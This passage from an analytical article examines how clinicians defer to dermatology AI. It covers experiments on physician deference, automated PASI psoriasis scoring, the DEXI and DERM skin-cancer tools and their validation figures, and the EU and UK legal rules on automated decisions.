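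For physicians, the order of the methods was almost the reverse of that for lay people. The plain prediction raised first-choice accuracy by 25.8 points, the heat map by 21.6, the similar images by 21.0 and the written explanation by 17.7. But the differences between methods were not significant, and the true difference between the plain prediction and the written explanation could plausibly be anywhere from 21 points in favour of the prediction to 4 points in favour of the explanation. The results are no evidence that explanations helped physicians diagnose, and only weak evidence that they hindered them.

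When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, with estimates of the change ranging from 0 to 2.1 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to wrong advice. Columbia DBMI says their expertise protected them, and Zewe reports that wrong advice did not mislead them.

The physicians' low starting accuracy makes this conclusion much weaker, because they had few correct answers to lose. When the advice was wrong, lay people with written explanations lost 21.1 points, or about 30% of their correct answers if their starting accuracy on those images was near the average of 70%. The same proportional loss would lower the physicians' accuracy by only 3.5 points from their starting 11.5%, which would be easy to miss in about 380 decisions.

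Accuracy also stays the same when a physician switches from one wrong answer to another. For example, a physician might diagnose a Lyme disease rash as ringworm, then switch to pityriasis rosea after seeing the AI suggest it. The physician has deferred to wrong advice but scores zero both times. To measure resistance to wrong advice, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

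The physicians often resisted correct advice too. With assistance, they put the right diagnosis first in about 33% of their answers, although the AI was right in about 79% of cases. Even if all their correct answers came from cases the AI got right, they put its diagnosis first in at most about 42% of those cases. Many apparently listed it second or third. Someone who gives little weight to any advice will resist bad advice even without being able to recognise it.

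The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students to check whether its difficulty explained the result. They called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. Both differences were significant.

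This measure can count people as deferential when they simply don't know the answer. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI has a 78% chance of missing both of two images on which the AI is wrong, and would then count as deferential. For a layperson who is right 70% of the time, the chance is 9%. If the students knew less than the physicians, more of them would count as deferential for that reason alone. The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%). The definition would produce some of this difference by itself, though the people who most need help may also be the easiest to mislead.

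The written explanations had one apparent benefit for physicians. The correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. If this held up in practice, physicians would know better when to ask a dermatologist. But only about 38 physicians received written explanations, and the result is a comparison between people, so it doesn't show that individual physicians learned to recognise their own mistakes.

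The AI in this experiment was also unrealistically accurate. The model's balanced accuracy on the four main diseases was only 48%, but the researchers chose images on which it would be right about 79% of the time. They disclosed this choice, which was meant to show every participant a similar mix. A physician using the actual model would have seen many more wrong predictions.

The AI's accuracy may also affect who benefits. In this experiment, the gap between physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin fell from 4.6 to 2.9 percentage points with AI assistance, though the change could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues compare this with earlier work by Groh and colleagues, in which the gap narrowed with an AI that was 84% accurate but widened with one that was 47% accurate.

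### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both of their experiments, Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Half gave their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's answer. The other half saw the image and the AI's answer together, gave a diagnosis, and then reviewed it with the AI's answer hidden.

Final accuracy was practically the same whether or not the AI's answer came first, both for lay people (P = 0.65) and for physicians (P = 0.57). The order did seem to affect deference. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, though the difference was not significant for any of the four methods. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, for those with written explanations.

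That last figure has received some attention because it suggests that even physicians defer when a fluent explanation comes first, but it comes from small groups. The 153 physicians were divided among four methods and two orders, leaving about 19 in each group, so 19 points is a difference of three or four people. The measure of deference also has the weakness described above.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Their results are compatible with this advice but don't strongly support it, since final accuracy did not improve. A separate argument for it is that if the clinician's first diagnosis is on record, a later change shows that the AI had an influence, and someone can review those cases. If clinicians see the AI's answer first, nobody can tell whether those who agree with it reached the same diagnosis independently or copied it.

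### From the experiment to the clinic

All of these participants judged images on a screen, so they could not feel the skin, ask how long a lesion had been there or compare it with the patient's other moles. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well clinicians resist bad advice, since a physician could not catch a wrong prediction by asking about a recent tick bite, for example. However, the participants also had no other patients waiting, and a busy clinician may check less.

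The proportion of melanomas among the images also affects how often a melanoma prediction is right. In the 2025 eye-tracking study, half of the lesions were melanomas. With that mix, a system that correctly classified 86.5% of melanomas and 86.5% of moles would be right in 86.5% of its melanoma predictions. In a clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas, the same system would find about 17 of the 20 melanomas among 1,000 lesions and raise 132 false alarms, so only 12% of its melanoma predictions would be right. Dermatologists who followed it as readily as in the experiment would remove many harmless moles. They would probably soon become more sceptical, but an experiment with 16 images and no feedback can't show how quickly, or whether they would start to ignore correct warnings too.

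Xu and colleagues recruited participants online, used attention checks, and excluded people who answered too quickly or too slowly. Still, their statistical tables for the physicians include an age group "under 18", so at least one participant must have either entered the wrong age or not been a physician. A 2024 version of GPT-4V generated the written explanations, and its instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. A newer model that also received the evidence against the diagnosis might mislead people less.

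None of these experiments tested severity scores. A clinician either accepts or rejects a diagnosis, but can move part of the way towards a score. Suppose a dermatologist would have given a patient with psoriasis a PASI of 9.8 and the software reports 10.4. If the dermatologist averages the two, the score becomes 10.1, which is above the threshold of 10 for the drug. The dermatologist might not notice having deferred to the software, because a change of 0.3 is much smaller than the usual disagreement between two raters.

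Researchers could measure this kind of deference without knowing the correct score. They could show the same photographs to two groups of dermatologists, with a reported PASI of 10.4 for one group and 12.4 for the other. If the two groups' average scores then differed by 1 point, the dermatologists would have followed half of the 2-point difference between the reported scores. Repeating the experiment with subscores, outlines or heat maps would show which of these, if any, makes dermatologists rely less on the score they are checking.

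## Checking automated scores in clinical use

In one small experiment, clinicians who saw an automated psoriasis score moved their own scores towards it. Okamoto and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence for the automated single-shot assessment of psoriasis severity*, 2022) trained a convolutional network to compute a simplified PASI from one photograph of the trunk. Their collection had 705 photographs, and the network learned to reproduce one psoriasis expert's scores. Thirteen dermatologists and nine medical students then scored ten photographs that were not used to train the network, looked at its scores and revised their own.

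The revised scores were closer to the network's, to one another and to the expert's. According to HealthDay's *AI System Could Help Clinicians Assess Psoriasis Severity* (2022), the researchers concluded that consulting the AI's scores makes dermatologists more consistent, even if they don't use those scores directly.

Scores can become more consistent and less accurate at the same time. Suppose a patient's correct PASI score is 10, five dermatologists give 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the software gives 13. If each dermatologist moves halfway towards the software's score, their scores become 10.5, 11, 11.5, 12 and 12.5. Their average distance from the software's score falls from 3 points to 1.5, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores falls from 4 points to 2, but their average error rises from 1.2 points to 1.5. If the software had given 10, the same movement would have halved the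 average error.

The move towards the expert's scores is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the network had learned that expert's scoring habits. If the expert rates redness strictly, the network will too, and so will anyone who partly copies it. A better reference would be the average score of several dermatologists who had examined the patients and had no part in the training. A control group that rescored the photographs without the AI would have shown how much of the change came from taking a second look. The clinicians did score the photographs before using the AI, so the researchers could at least compare their scores before and after using it.

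Consistency still matters when a decision depends on how much a patient has improved, since different clinicians may score the two visits. Some errors that affect both scores cancel out when improvement is calculated as a percentage. If software makes every score 20% too high, a fall from 12 to 3 becomes a fall from 14.4 to 3.6, which is still a 75% improvement. But if it adds one point to every score, the fall is from 13 to 4, which is a 69% improvement.

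### A one-step error at follow-up

Suppose a patient with psoriasis starts treatment with a PASI of 12.0. After 16 weeks, the head and arms are clear, and the plaques on the legs and trunk have faded. The software makes a single mistake, giving the legs an area score of 4 instead of 3. Each calculation below is weight × sum of the three signs × area score:

| | Legs | Trunk | PASI | Improvement |
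|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings | 0.4 × 2 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.3 × 2 × 1 = 0.6 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Software's ratings | 0.4 × 2 × 4 = 3.2 | 0.3 × 2 × 1 = 0.6 | 3.8 | 68% |

The mistake could be as small as estimating that psoriasis covers 51% of the legs when it covers 48%. Under the NICE rule, this patient would have to stop the drug unless their quality-of-life score had also improved by five points. Another wrong rating might cancel this one, as in the agreement studies, but the dermatologist can't rely on that.

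Doctors disagree with software, and with each other, about this kind of rating. Huang and colleagues followed one patient through treatment, comparing scores from their model and three doctors. After the first phase, the model gave the legs an area score of 2, while the doctors gave 3, 3 and 2. For redness, the model gave 3, and the doctors gave 3, 2 and 2. Because every redness score was at least 2, the one-point difference in area changed the total score by at least 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points, the same as the error in the example. Since the doctors also disagreed with each other, nobody could tell whether the model was wrong.

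### What a clinician can check, and how long it takes

An outline can show the dermatologist whether the software has missed plaques or wrongly counted shadows or discoloured skin where the psoriasis has healed. Nobody can reliably tell by eye whether psoriasis covers 48% or 51% of an area, but software can count the pixels exactly once the outline is right.

The percentage also depends on how much healthy skin the photographs show. Suppose the patient's legs fill 1,000,000 pixels and plaques cover 480,000 of them, or 48%. If shorts hide 50,000 pixels of healthy skin, the software divides 480,000 by 950,000 and gets 50.5%. The area score rises from 3 to 4 even though every outline is correct. The dermatologist also has to check that the photographs show the whole region, front and back.

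Some ratings require an in-person examination, where the dermatologist can feel how thick a plaque is, look at its colour in good light, and ask whether the patient put on moisturiser that morning. Roxana Daneshjou makes a similar point about skin cancer in Medscape's *AI Can Flag Skin Cancer With Near-Perfect Accuracy* (2023), saying that an in-person examination adds skin texture and the patient's history to what a photograph shows.

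Okamoto and colleagues describe ordinary PASI scoring as complicated and time-consuming, which is part of the appeal of automating it. A dermatologist who re-rates all sixteen values to check an automated score saves no time. If each rating takes ten seconds, the check takes nearly three minutes, not counting the time to open the photographs or undress the patient.

A quicker check starts with the ratings that could change the decision. In the example, the software reports a total of 3.8, and the patient needs 3.0 or less to reach 75%. These are the effects of lowering one rating by one step:

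| Correction | New PASI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Redness, thickness or scaling on the legs | 2.2 | 82% |
| Leg area | 3.0 | 75% |
| Trunk area | 3.2 | 73% |
| Redness, thickness or scaling on the trunk | 3.5 | 71% |

Only a correction to the leg ratings would be enough on its own, so the dermatologist can begin with those four ratings instead of all sixteen. Software could produce this list using only the PASI formula.

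This shortcut would bias the results if clinics used it only for patients whose reported improvement falls just short of 75%. Corrections would then mostly raise the reported improvement, while a patient whose reported improvement is 77% but whose true improvement is 70% would pass unchecked. To avoid this bias, clinics would have to apply the same check on both sides of the threshold.

The baseline score needs its own check before treatment starts. If the correct baseline in the example had been 11.0 instead of 12.0, a follow-up score of 3.0 would be an improvement of 73% rather than 75%. By week 16, the dermatologist can't feel plaques that have disappeared and has only the old photographs for checking the baseline.

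### DEXI, a score that lists its features

DEXI, short for Dermoscopy Explainable Intelligence, gives a skin lesion a score from 0 to 10 for how likely it is to be cancer. HealthDay (2026) reports that DEXI is part of an imaging system for tracking lesions over time, and that it also identifies features that contributed to the score, such as asymmetry, border and colour. In October 2026, Katherine Holder, Jenny Link and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published a study of 261 lesions from 178 patients. Doctors had removed tissue from every lesion, so the researchers could compare DEXI's scores with the microscope findings.

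Another report by HealthDay (2026) gives the average scores for three groups of lesions: 2.5 for 160 benign lesions, 6.0 for 14 melanomas and 7.8 for 65 other skin cancers. The remaining 22 lesions fall outside these groups. Melanoma is the deadliest of the common skin cancers, yet the melanomas scored lower on average than the other skin cancers. A clinician who treated the score as a measure of danger might see a patient with a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma scored 8 before a patient with a melanoma scored 6.

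The researchers proposed a cut-off of 3.0 for deciding between biopsy and monitoring. HealthDay reports that DEXI caught 93.7% of cancers at this cut-off, while Infobae's *Cómo funciona la herramienta con IA que podría ser clave para detectar* (2026) gives 93.4%. HealthDay's figure fits the three groups' total of 79 cancers, since 74 of 79 is 93.7% and no whole number out of 79 gives 93.4%. Both outlets report that DEXI correctly classified 75% of the benign lesions, or 120 of 160.

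Overall sensitivity is a poor guide to how well DEXI detects melanoma in this study, because only 14 of the 79 cancers were melanomas. If all five missed cancers were melanomas, DEXI found only 9 of the 14. The researchers also chose the cut-off using the same lesions they used to measure its accuracy, which tends to make a result look better than it will be on new patients.

In a larger test in Barcelona, DEXI missed many melanomas. Serra-García, Ferrera and colleagues (2026) applied it to 423 high-risk patients, using cut-offs fixed in advance, and reported the results in *External Validation and Characterization of a Convolutional Neural Network*. One of the researchers works for the manufacturer, Canfield Scientific.

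| Cut-off | Cancers found (of 334) | Melanomas found (of 117) | Benign lesions below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 94.9% | 87.2% | 71.4% |
| 2.5 | 89.8% | 77.8% | 84.8% |
| 3.5 | 81.4% | 64.1% | 90.3% |

The Mayo Clinic's cut-off of 3.0 lies between the last two rows, so it would have missed between 26 and 42 of the 117 melanomas. Most of these melanomas were at a very early stage, and 70% had not yet grown below the outer layer of the skin. This fits Infobae's report that DEXI also had difficulty with very early lesions and severely atypical moles at the Mayo Clinic.

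The figures for benign lesions also depend on which lesions the researchers included. In Barcelona, most of the benign moles had remained stable during follow-up, and 76% of these scored below 1.5. Of the benign moles that doctors had considered suspicious enough to remove, only 47% scored below 1.5. DEXI was therefore less able to rule out cancer in suspicious moles, for which a dermatologist would most want a second opinion.

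One of the melanomas DEXI missed was in a 49-year-old woman who had already had four. Her doctors removed the lesion after total body photography showed a subtle change in its border. DEXI doesn't take a patient's age, medication or history of melanoma into account, so a low score is a poor reason to cancel a biopsy when the history or a change in the lesion suggests cancer.

A dermatologist can compare the listed features with the image, but they are harder to use than PASI subscores. A dermatologist who corrects a PASI subscore can recalculate the total, but one who disagrees about the border can't work out what the DEXI score should have been unless a public formula connects asymmetry, border and colour to it. The comparison with biopsies also tested only the score, so it gives no evidence that the listed features determined it.

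Link's account suggests that validation helped her more than the explanation. She told the Mayo Clinic's press office that she used to see the scores without knowing exactly what to do with them. The features were of limited help until she had a cut-off and an estimate of its accuracy. She now uses the score alongside other information and advises against relying on it alone.

### Patients discharged without a clinician's review

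In some English hospitals, software can discharge a patient referred for suspected skin cancer without a clinician looking at the images. At a dermatology congress in autumn 2026, Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues presented results for 8,391 patients who went through this pathway at two hospital sites (HealthDay, 2026). The software first checked that each image was dermoscopic and of adequate quality, then classified the lesion, giving priority to the more dangerous diagnoses. It discharged patients whose lesions it classified as benign and sent high-risk cases to a dermatologist, who assessed the images remotely.

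The software is apparently DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics. The company's *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) lists an NHS study with the same headline result, a 62% gain in dermatologists' capacity. Clinics also record the patient's medical history, but according to the company's *The world's most advanced AI skin cancer pathways*, DERM assesses only the dermoscopic images.

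DERM classified 37% of patients at one site and 32% at the other as suitable for discharge. After exclusions, the actual discharge rates were 31% and 25%, or about 2,100 to 2,600 people. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the pathway saved clinicians 2,851 hours compared with face-to-face care, or about 20 minutes per patient. The biopsy rate was 26% to 29%, compared with 43% in face-to-face care.

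An explanation can't prevent a wrong discharge if nobody reads it. In the autonomous pathway, no dermatologist would notice if DERM responded to a hair or a gel bubble and called a melanoma benign. In an earlier UK study that Medscape describes, the AI flagged 189 of 190 skin cancers among 6,900 patients, and a dermatologist who saw both the images and the AI's answer caught the remaining one. Without that review, patients' safety depends on how well researchers have tested the software and on whether anyone finds out about its mistakes.

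*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the company's monitoring data, which show that DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out skin cancer and finds about 98% of skin cancers. The 99.5% figure needs a baseline for comparison, because most referred patients don't have cancer. NIHR ARC KSS, a health research body that took part in evaluating DERM, reports that 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, so discharging patients at random would be right 94% of the time.

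The company's figures for cancers found (98%) and discharged patients who have cancer (0.5%) are roughly consistent. About 60 of every 1,000 referred patients have cancer, so software that finds 98% of cancers would miss about 1.2. If it discharged 300 of those 1,000 patients, about 0.4% of the discharged group would have cancer. At the company's rate of 0.5%, the 2,100 to 2,600 people discharged in the two-site study would include 10 to 13 with skin cancer.

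Stanciuc also cites a 2024 report that consultants at Edge Health wrote for NHS England. It found that dermatologists who ruled out melanoma face to face were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for DERM, among patients with a similar rate of disease. This favours DERM, but its decisions may have been easier. Software that discharges only the third of patients with the most obviously harmless lesions has an easier task than a dermatologist who must also decide about the rest.

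DERM's accuracy may also be lower on harder cases. Helen Marsden of Skin Analytics and colleagues tested a version called DERM+ on lesions that doctors had already selected for biopsy. It found 93.7% of 126 melanomas and correctly cleared only 24.4% of the benign lesions, according to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026). (The 93.7% happens to match DEXI's figure, but DEXI's covers all skin cancers.)

Missed cancers are hard to count because discharged patients don't have a biopsy, so a mistake is found only if the patient returns or the cancer appears in another record. HealthDay reports that false negatives were rare in the two-site study and that the researchers found no adverse outcomes in the available follow-up. This is reassuring about mistakes that become apparent quickly, but an early melanoma may take longer to cause harm.

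A hospital could learn more by having dermatologists examine a random sample of the patients the software discharges. If they found no cancer among n patients, the true rate would very probably be below 3/n, so they would need to examine about 600 patients without finding a cancer to be that confident that the rate was below 0.5%. This would take some of the time the software saves, but far less than checking everyone.

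The time saved has not reliably shortened waiting lists. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues) compared waiting times at 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced an AI triage system. It found no consistent change in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis. Some trusts improved and others got worse.

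In May 2025, NICE recommended DERM for early use while researchers gather further evidence. Its use is nevertheless growing quickly. All 18 NHS trusts in South East England are introducing it from autumn 2026, in addition to the 25 trusts that already had it.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision uses health data, it generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The patient can also ask for human intervention and contest the decision. These duties are narrower than a right to an explanation of any algorithm's output, which people often say the GDPR gives everyone.

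For these decisions, the GDPR also requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about a credit check, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula is not enough, and a heat map probably isn't either, because it shows only locations.

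Whether a PASI score falls under Article 22 depends on what the dermatologist does with it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the same court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a PASI of 10.4 could count as an automated decision if the dermatologist signs whatever the software reports. If the dermatologist checks the ratings and sometimes changes them, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, and neither does the duty to explain the logic.

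The UK GDPR applies to the autonomous skin cancer pathway. Parliament relaxed the rules on automated decisions in 2025 but kept stricter conditions for decisions that use health data. The two hospital sites asked patients to consent to an autonomous decision, and 86% did.

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs certification by an outside body, which covers most software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. Article 13 requires manufacturers to make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also state in the instructions how accurate the system is and describe known circumstances in which it may be unsafe. The manufacturer of a scorer that can't give the highest grades, like the one by Schaap and colleagues, would have to disclose this limitation.

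Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't prescribe subscores, outlines or heat maps, so manufacturers have some freedom in how they meet the design requirement.

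Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for high-risk uses on a separate list. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, so a PASI scorer might qualify if an authority used it to decide who gets a drug. Being a medical device doesn't by itself put a system on the list.

The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices were due to apply from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to August 2, 2028. Until then, medical device law requires manufacturers to show that their software is safe and performs as intended, but the AI Act's high-risk duties on transparency and human oversight don't bind them.
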